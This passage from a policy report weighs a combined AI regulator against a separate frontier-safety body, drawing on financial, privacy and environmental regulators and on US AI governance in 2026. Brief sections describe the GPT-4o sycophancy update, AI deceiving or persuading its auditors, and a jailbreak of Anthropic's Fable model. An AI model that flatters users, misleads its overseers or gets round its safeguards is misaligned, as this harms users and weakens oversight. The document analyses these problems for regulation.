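Britain's 2013 reform followed the twin-peaks design, which Australia had used since 1998. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices their conduct, enforces company law and oversees financial markets. If regulators failed mainly because one of these missions crowded out the other, Australia should have avoided the worst failures.

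Australia's government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, to investigate misconduct in finance in late 2017. Hawkins, writing for the Australian parliament, reports that Hayne held seven rounds of public hearings in 2018 and made 76 recommendations. According to Corporate Law and Governance (2019), he found widespread misconduct that often went unpunished or was punished too lightly for its seriousness. He held boards and senior managers primarily responsible.

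ASIC had no duty to keep banks sound, so that duty cannot explain its weak enforcement. Hayne mostly criticized the tools it chose. He wanted it to take more companies to court, and Money Management's *Twin peaks should co-regulate, sharpen teeth* quotes his view that an infringement notice, a penalty issued without a trial, would "rarely be an appropriate enforcement tool" against a large corporation. An agency can issue many such notices in the time it takes to win one big case. ASIC therefore seems to have let easy, countable work displace harder work, which is a version of the multitask problem within a single mission. A separate frontier body could do the same.

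Hayne nevertheless recommended keeping the design. "Retain twin peaks" is the first recommendation on regulators from the Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry (2019). According to a law firm's summary on the Australian Institute of Company Directors website, he wanted no material change to ASIC's remit. Most of the changes he proposed concerned the boundary between the two agencies. He recommended a legal duty to cooperate, shared regulation of pension funds and joint responsibility for the rules that hold bank executives accountable. He also wanted a new independent authority to assess both regulators.

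These recommendations suggest that two decades of separation had left the agencies working together less well than they should. However, Hayne was investigating misconduct and did not compare Australia with a country that had one regulator, so his support for twin peaks is an informed opinion.

The record on soundness is mixed too. Supporters of twin peaks often cite the fact that no large Australian bank failed in 2008, but the country also had strong mining exports to China and a relatively cautious mortgage market. HIH, one of Australia's largest insurers, collapsed in 2001 even though its supervisor, APRA, had no consumer cases to distract it.

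### Complaints to European data protection authorities

European privacy regulators provide the most direct testimony about complaints. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 70 interviews with officials in all 27 member states, held between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA usually spoke to three people at each authority, including the head and someone who handled complaints or investigations.

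EU law requires authorities to respond to every complaint, including petty or repetitive ones, and most said they lack the time and people to do so. Many put complaints ahead of other duties, such as advising on new laws and teaching companies and public bodies about their obligations. Some could not open investigations on their own initiative into uses of data that might put people at risk. These investigations are the most like technical evaluation, because officials must look for a danger that nobody has reported.

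The interviewers asked about experiences and did not compare caseloads, budgets or hours. The officials they interviewed blamed a lack of money at least as much as the duty to answer complaints, though the head of any public agency has a reason to tell researchers that it needs more money. But a shortage of money cannot explain why authorities cut back on own-initiative work rather than on complaints, while the legal duty to answer complaints can. Nobody seems to sue an authority for failing to open an investigation on its own initiative, but officials told FRA that people increasingly take authorities to court for responding too slowly.

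This is strong evidence about duties to answer complaints but weaker evidence about combining two missions, because complaints and own-initiative investigations both serve data protection, and much the same lawyers and technical staff can work on either. Authorities have saved time by grouping similar complaints, using standard replies and automating some steps. An AI regulator could copy these methods before concluding that consumer cases left no room for other work. Many of the authorities also compete with private companies for technical experts and often lose, and an AI regulator would have the same trouble.

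### Waste sites and indoor air

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its own managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that each still posed and compared the rankings with what the agency was doing. According to a later summary by GAO, Congress's audit office, hazardous waste sites were getting a great deal of public attention and federal money although the group thought their risk relatively low. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the group considered more dangerous, were getting far less of both.

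The EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' rankings. Polls at the time showed high concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming. That supports the view that visible problems attract resources, but Congress also shaped the agency's priorities. The EPA worked under about a dozen separate statutes, each with its own standards, and GAO found that these left it little freedom to set priorities by risk. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) also lists poor data and the agency's own bureaucratic habits as causes.

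Another limitation is that the rankings measured the risk remaining after the EPA's work, so a problem might rank low because the agency had spent heavily on it. Cutting that spending could have brought the risk back. Anyone who audits a combined AI regulator will face the same difficulty with frontier evaluation.

The experts' judgments were also open to dispute, and the EPA asked outsiders on a 39-member committee of its Science Advisory Board to review them. The committee proposed ways to improve the rankings in the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990). LSU Law calls the 1987 report "a cudgel" in later fights over whether every environmental rule should have to pass a cost-benefit test. An AI regulator that published a similar comparison might help Congress correct its priorities, but opponents could use it to cut the budget of whichever division came out badly.

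The EPA did not have two missions in the way that the FSA did, and its experience does not clearly suggest that a combined AI regulator would favour consumer cases over frontier risks. Waste sites were frightening and newsworthy, while indoor air pollution was an everyday hazard. In AI, the frightening and newsworthy problem could easily be a model that escapes its developer's control, and the everyday one could be voice-cloning fraud. After the Hugging Face incident, it isn't obvious which problem politicians would rather fund.

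### Carrigan's study of 144 agencies

Carrigan tried to find out whether agencies with several missions usually do worse, which case studies of disasters cannot show. His 2012 dissertation, which became a book in 2017, uses scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to rate nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies. For each agency, he calculated an average score, from 0 to 100, for how far its programmes had achieved their goals, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

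He then separated the agencies that combined regulation with other work from those that did not. The other work might be paying grants, collecting revenue or doing research.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the rest, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leanings, and the same when he compared only agencies within the same department. Agencies that combined, for example, research with other programmes did no worse than average, so mixing in general was not the problem.

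The scores are an imperfect measure. Officials in George W. Bush's administration awarded them, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored noticeably higher. A difference in political leaning like that between the Labor and Interior Departments corresponded to about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing missions. A Cato Institute review of the book points out that a regulator could score well by efficiently destroying an industry, because the scores measure whether an agency met its goals, not whether those goals were good.

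The result fits the crowding-out argument only loosely, though it is often taken as support for single-mission agencies. If one job regularly took resources from the other, one should score well and the other badly. Inside the mixed agencies, the regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2, both poor scores. Confusion about priorities is a better explanation, and Carrigan found some evidence for it. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. This accounted for only part of the performance gap between mixed agencies and others. The averages could still hide crowding out. If regulation lost resources in half of the agencies and gained them in the other half, the two scores would be about equal.

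The study's definition of a mixed agency is a bigger problem when applying the findings to AI. An agency that enforced consumer law and licensed frontier models would have only regulatory programmes, so Carrigan would count it as regulation only. That group had the highest scores, though 11 agencies are too few to prove much. The combined regulator would join the low-scoring group if Congress also told it to run a research programme or promote the American AI industry.

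### What decided which mission lost

The theory that agencies favour work their overseers can measure explains the European privacy authorities well and the FSA fairly well, but it explains the Fed less well. Politicians can see a family losing its home much more easily than a bank with too little capital, so the theory predicts that the Fed would favour consumer protection. One possible reason it did not is that the Fed funds itself from its earnings and does not need Congress to approve its budget. Yet the FSA was also independent of the annual budget, because it was funded by fees from the firms it regulated, and it favoured consumer protection.

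The agencies' histories may matter more. The Fed had been a central bank for 80 years before Congress gave it the broad mortgage power, and economists and bank examiners ran it. Consumer protection was a late addition to their work. The FSA inherited a series of mis-selling scandals that its managers spent years cleaning up. Each agency neglected the job where there had been no recent crisis. The FSA improved its supervision of insurers after Equitable Life and of banks after Northern Rock, and the Fed wrote its mortgage rules after the crash. This explanation deserves some caution because it is easy to fit to events after the fact, but it explains better than visibility does why the two agencies neglected opposite jobs.

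Leaders' beliefs also mattered. The FSA's managers thought the financial system had become safer, and as late as the spring of 2008 they did not rate any of the largest British banks as high-risk. Greenspan thought lenders had good reasons of their own to avoid bad loans. Each agency neglected the task its leaders considered least necessary. Politicians can also lead an agency to neglect a task. Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, which both regulated offshore drilling and collected the government's revenue from it until the Gulf oil spill of 2010. Critics blamed the agency's lax regulation on its conflicting missions, but Carrigan concluded that political and public support for more drilling had also shaped its priorities.

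If this is right, which mission a combined AI regulator neglects will probably depend on where the agency comes from. One that grew out of the FTC would start with litigators and a tradition of winning refunds, and would probably neglect frontier evaluation. One that grew out of the federal testing centre or the intelligence agencies might neglect chatbot injuries, as the Fed neglected mortgage abuses. Congress would have to ring-fence a different division in each case, and if it followed the usual advice to protect the evaluators, it could end up protecting the stronger division.

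In December 2026 the Hugging Face incident and the deaths linked to chatbots are both recent, so a new agency would have trouble ignoring either. The FSA's experience suggests that the danger to frontier evaluation would come later, after several years without a serious accident, when the evaluators' work looked least necessary and the agency's head had new consumer scandals to deal with.

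## How much expertise and data the two jobs share

A merger makes most sense if consumer protection and frontier safety use the same people, tests and data, because an agency is less likely to neglect its evaluators in quiet years when its consumer cases depend on them. The table rates the overlap for seven inputs. These ratings are judgments, since no agency has measured the overlap.

| Input | Overlap | Reason |
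|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Shared | Training records, internal warnings and launch decisions matter in both jobs |
| Legal investigators | Shared | Both jobs involve compelling evidence and interviewing staff, though frontier work needs fewer lawyers |
| Red-teaming of safeguards (trying to get past a model's filters) | Shared | Similar tricks work whether the request is for a sexual deepfake or a weapon |
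| Model access | Partly shared | Consumer cases need the version customers used, while frontier evaluators need unreleased versions and ones without safeguards |
| Behavioural tests | Partly shared | One set of conversations can serve both jobs, but each asks different questions about it |
| Incident reports | Partly shared | One office could receive them all, but different events matter to each job |
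| Cleared specialists | Separate | Consumer cases rarely need weapons expertise, and open courts cannot hear secret results |

### Records, lawyers and model access

Company documents are the easiest input to share. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, under which a developer would write its own safety report and decide what to redact. Khan suggests that the developer also file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which could then check that the public report is complete. That copy would be as useful to consumer lawyers as to evaluators, because it could show what a company knew before a launch.

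Investigators can also work on both kinds of case. The FTC is already using consumer lawyers to look into incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The European Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A frontier AI regulator with the power to fine would need people who can do this kind of investigative work. But consumer agencies already have plenty of lawyers, so sharing them saves less than sharing engineers would.

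Access to models is harder to share. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's Council on Foreign Relations article says American developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Britain also depends on developers' goodwill. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

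If developers' granting of access stays voluntary, a combined agency that can sue them could end up with less data than a testing body that can't.

It is hard to define which AI incidents companies should report. A bipartisan House draft would make large frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" to the government (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a similar law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. A definition written for escaped AI agents would miss a chatbot that fed a user's delusion, but one broad enough to include that case could make a few important near-misses hard to find among thousands of chat complaints. The EU has at least opened separate confidential reporting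 channels for AI company employees and users.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the most promising subject for joint work. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then used. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

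OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

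OpenAI's review before launch did not stop the update. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and, for potential frontier models, with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

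Suppose an agency tests a current chatbot with a simulated user who, over 40 messages, becomes steadily more convinced that his neighbours are spying on him. In this invented example, the chatbot endorses the belief in 12 of 200 conversations, and in 30 of 200 when it can remember earlier chats.

Consumer investigators would want to know which version the company was selling on the day a user was harmed. That would take some work for GPT-4o, because within about five days a user could have talked to the old model, the update, the update with OpenAI's corrective instructions, or the old model again. Investigators would also ask how many real conversations resembled the test, whether clinicians thought the replies were harmful, and what the company had told parents. The expert testers' doubts might be the investigators' best evidence that the company had been warned.

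Safety evaluators would care more about the cause. They might ask the developer for two copies of the model, one trained with the users' ratings and one without, and run the test on both. They would then check whether a model that had learned to please users also told its supervisors what they wanted to hear, for instance by approving a colleague's faulty safety test. If it did, the flattery would be an early sign of a frontier safety problem. Otherwise, it would matter much less to the evaluators, though it would still be serious for users.

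The two teams could therefore share the transcripts, the testing software and the company's launch records. The clinicians and customer logs would be useful mainly to the investigators, and the specially trained copies mainly to the evaluators.

### Measuring persuasion

Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have produced a study that both kinds of regulator could use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

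The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, compared with 6.9 points for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind even after they had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

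The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, so the advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can supply. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and a chat with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months.

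A consumer agency should still worry, because a fraudster needs a victim to pay only once. Frontier evaluators have a similar concern. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it, and the system would also need to succeed only once.

An agency would not win a consumer case with the study alone, because the researchers told the models to persuade and the participants were volunteers who had signed up for online surveys. A court would want to know what a company's own chatbot said to its customers. But the agency could test that chatbot with the same method, which would save much of the work of designing a study.

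The institute did this research without any duty to enforce consumer law, and any consumer agency can read the results. Two agencies can share the knowledge without merging when researchers can publish their methods and findings.

### Cyber and biological tests

Results are much harder to publish when they could help an attacker. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects data. According to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, the companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are consulting the US government about what to disclose and when. Details of the weaknesses would be of little use to a lawyer working on consumer harms.

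The staff are different too. Britain's AI Security Institute requires security clearance for its cyber team and normally expects applicants to have lived in the country for five years, according to an August job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The team builds realistic practice networks for models to attack, a skill that is of little help in judging whether a chatbot gave a depressed teenager dangerous advice.

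Cyber evaluators try to measure the most a model can do when an attacker gives it time and money, while consumer investigators usually want to know how often a product goes wrong in ordinary use. The institute warned in July that tests with small computing budgets could understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A consumer test would gain less from spending more on each conversation than from running many more conversations.

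The two jobs can share some tools. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running and scoring tests, which the country's technology department calls an international reference point in its annual report (DSIT, July 2026). Engineers can use Inspect to test whether a model flatters users as well as whether it can hack computers.

### Staff and budgets

Britain has the largest government testing team. Its AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. By July it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The government announced another £120 million for it in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Most of its job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top level a technical allowance makes up almost half of the salary. These salaries are generous for civil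 servants but far below the roughly $1 million that Thomas thinks a first-rate AI engineer costs.

The US testing centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more at private companies. He hopes to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre has also lost staff and has no permanent head.

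Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. It also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. The American team has a strong reputation, so its size and budget are a likely reason for the difference, though politics may be another.

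The EU's AI Office has about 145 staff, but only around 35 of them oversee the most powerful models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The article says this oversight will probably take more than 150 people and that rigid pay scales have slowed hiring. Other counts of the team range from 36 to 38. The team is one of six units in the office and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025 (tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*).

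The FTC's strength is its lawyers, investigators and economists. Putting CAISI inside the FTC would give its evaluators more lawyers to work with, but probably few new colleagues who could test a model.

### Pooling scarce experts or protecting them

The usual argument for pooling expertise is that good evaluators are scarce. If a government can hire only 30, two agencies with 15 each may both be too small to keep up with new models. But regulators can share expertise without merging. Obernolte calls the American centre's evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The EU has a 60-member Scientific Panel of outside experts that advises both the AI Office and national authorities (The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*).

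Scarcity is also a reason to keep evaluators out of lawsuits, since an agency that assigns one to a case may not find a replacement. People who take a large pay cut to work for a government presumably care about the work. In its job notice, the British institute offers them early access to frontier models and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". Some would leave if they had to spend half the year preparing to testify, though others might think they should be investigating harms such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

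As an invented example, suppose 30 evaluators spend 60% of their time on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and 40% on safeguards and behaviour. If consumer cases could use half of the work on safeguards and behaviour, a combined agency would avoid duplicating the work of about six people. A lawsuit that occupied three evaluators for a year would cancel half of that year's saving.

Consumer work may also need protection from frontier work. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, similarly told AP that he thinks Washington's focus on national security is overshadowing consumer protection and privacy.

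It is probably best to pool the staff who test safeguards and behaviour, and to keep specialists with security clearances on frontier work. A trial could show whether pooling is worthwhile. Before a model's release, the FTC and CAISSI could each list the tests they need, then run the overlapping ones together. They would record how many hours this saved, which results each agency used, and whether the cyber tests finished late. They should also track whether the developer became less willing to hand over its next model.

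Britain could use records it already has to check whether consumer harms and frontier risks are connected. Researchers could take the institute's test results for 30 or more models and, for those that went on sale, compare them with complaints per million users. If the models that drew the most complaints about flattery were also the most likely to deceive their supervisors, consumer complaints would be an early warning of frontier risk, and one agency would have good reason to handle both. Thirty models is a small sample, and their users differ, so only a strong pattern would mean much.

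## Which arrangement better withstands political pressure

Good evaluators and plenty of data are little use to an agency if a president or a powerful company can decide what it does with them. Supporters of a combined regulator expect its size and popularity to protect it. If it had won refunds for millions of people, a politician who tried to weaken it would anger voters in every state. But whoever chose its head could change its policy on both chatbots and tests for weapons risks with one appointment.

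If the work is split between two agencies, one can act when the other fails. But the frontier AI regulator would probably be small, technical and unknown to most voters, so politicians could rename it, cut its funding or ignore it with little public backlash.

Two agencies provide full redundancy only if each can do the other's job. Suppose, for illustration, that any agency has a 30% chance of falling under hostile control over ten years. A combined regulator would have a 30% chance of failing at both jobs. If two specialised agencies failed independently, the chance of both failing would drop to 9%, but the chance of at least one failing would rise to 51%. If each agency could do both jobs, the chance of either job going undone would be only 9%. In practice, the same president would appoint both heads, so the agencies would often fail together.

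State attorneys general provide a backup for federal consumer protection in the United States, because they do not work for the president. More than ten of them have sued OpenAI, while the FTC had taken no formal action against the company by early November. No state appears to have a team that could replace the federal evaluators.

### The Supreme Court and the FTC

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to get her job back. On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from removal at will.

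Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. Some 80 laws let the FTC write binding rules, bring cases against companies and sue in federal court. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed commissioners to be protected from removal on the ground that the commission's work was not really executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the justices had already let Trump dismiss members of other agencies, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

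The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), it is uncertain whether the exception reaches beyond monetary policy. Putting an AI regulator inside the Fed therefore might not protect its leaders from being fired. Congress put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau there, and in 2020 the Court still let the president fire its director at will.

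Sunstein wants his proposed AI commission to be independent, to reduce political pressure. He wrote on September 11 that it is "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress has the power to make it independent. As a fallback, he suggests that the president publicly promise to remove commissioners only for good cause. No court could enforce the promise and a later president could ignore it, though breaking it might hurt a president politically. Trump, who has called a strong president the only guardrail AI needs, seems unlikely to make such a promise.

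The ruling weakens both designs, but more would be at stake with a combined regulator. Trump redirected the FTC, which enforces some 80 laws, by naming a new chair on his first day in office and firing two commissioners in March. The agency continued to return money to consumers and open investigations. A president can easily redirect a large agency, even though shutting it down is hard. With two agencies, a president would have to replace two heads, which is only slightly harder than replacing one.

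A separate testing institute might have one legal advantage over a combined regulator, which is that the president could not fire its head at will. The Court left open the possibility that officials who use no executive power can keep their protection from being fired this way. It said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. An institute that tested models and published the results, without making rules or punishing anyone, might therefore qualify for an exception that a combined regulator could not claim. No court has ruled on an institute of this kind, and it would still need an enforcement agency to act on its findings.

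It is less clear whether a president could fire the fixed-term deputy who might run a frontier division inside a combined agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court did not decide whether a president may directly fire "inferior officers", who answer to the head of an agency.

### Renaming the testing centre

The federal testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out its goals in May 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025, according to MeriTalk. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also gave it a new mission.

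| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Risks | Potential and emerging risks from advanced models | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Partners | Industry, civil society, foreign institutes | Industry, the military, intelligence agencies and other departments |
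| Foreign models | Not among the stated goals | Test rivals' models for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperate on safety science | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules and secure American dominance of standards |

The centre gained a clearer security role and a duty to examine foreign models, but the science of safety is no longer its stated purpose and civil society is no longer a partner. The new list of risks omits loss of control, though the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive. The instruction to oppose foreign regulation is odd for a testing laboratory, because a report that an American model was dangerous could help a foreign government justify its rules.

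In practice, less changed than the wording suggests. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for an advocacy group, described the new centre as continuing the institute's core mission. Transformer found in July 2026 that the centre was still testing frontier models and had some of the best technical staff in Washington. Nobody had cut its budget, and a loan from a federal technology fund added about $5 million for the year.

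The more serious interference came in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall, his successor, left after three months. In May the Commerce Department took down a description of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. The order to stop publishing assessments followed in June.

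In November two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear the White House could mute findings to please the industry, but nobody has yet pointed to an altered finding. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

The latest renaming, to CAISSI, changed little else. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mission almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI". In September, Trump had ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

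The administration could do all this easily because Congress has never authorised the centre. A president can replace the FTC's leaders but cannot rename the commission or take away its power to sue. The centre's troubles may therefore be due more to its lack of a statute than to its size. Britain also renamed its institute, but has since given it more money, so a small technical body can do well when ministers value it.

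### The June export controls

In June 2026 the United States had evaluators but no frontier AI regulator. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

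The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He thinks the department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. He also doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members had doubts too. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out.

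The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found one in Fable. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without one.

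An evaluator could have helped settle this by giving the same code to Fable and its competitors. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the order, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

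White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get past the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted the controls, though Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider. Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak by then. It also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

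Late in the month the White House also got OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

The government could clearly act fast without a regulator, but Anthropic lacked a published standard, a written finding and a clear way to appeal. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials use blunt tools because they have no trusted process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set out in law. Either a combined regulator or a separate frontier body could run that process, so the episode gives good reason to have a regulator but little reason to prefer one kind over the other.

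The government's treatment of Anthropic points to a danger in combining powers. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, which was fighting the decision in court, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. With a combined regulator, a president who wanted to punish a company could have a single appointee hold up its next model and open a consumer case against it.

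Congress could learn more from CAISI's unpublished assessment of Fable. If the evaluators found the jailbreak minor, officials overrode their own experts. If the evaluators gave no clear answer, a stronger legal role for them would have changed little in June.

### Capture by a few companies

Capture is an agency's drift toward the interests of the companies it regulates. It can happen without bribes when officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them every day but rarely from the public.

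A regulator of about five frontier companies looks more exposed to political pressure than one with thousands of firms under it. Each company has enough at stake to contest every decision, and five companies can agree on a common position more easily than 5,000 can. Each also controls models and technical knowledge that the regulator needs. Many people with experience of frontier models have worked for one of the five or might want to. If a past job at Anthropic disqualifies someone from running the testing centre, the government has few experienced candidates left. If it does not, former employees of the companies will probably run the agency.

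But having many firms to oversee gives a regulator little protection, as the complaints about FINRA suggest. The largest firms in a big industry can dominate its lobbying, and a regulator with thousands to watch may know little about any of them. Frontier companies also compete with each other and have the skill to expose a weak review of a rival's model. Amazon's discovery shows how useful an outside company can be. Rivals could exaggerate flaws to delay a competitor, although Amazon had reasons not to, since it invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

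A merged agency would still face these five companies, which would also be among the largest defendants in its consumer cases. A merger would bring in parents, state officials and smaller firms, who might object if the agency became too friendly with OpenAI, but they would mostly be watching the consumer side. A company could pay a generous settlement over its chatbot and still get an easy review of its next model. Having so few companies probably makes capture more likely in frontier work, mainly because outsiders cannot check secret evaluations, and a merger would keep those evaluations secret.

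Companies that can reach the president's advisers do not need to capture an agency. Business leaders influenced the June decision without going through the testing centre. The centre is also close to industry by official policy, because Lutnick made it the companies' main contact in 2025.

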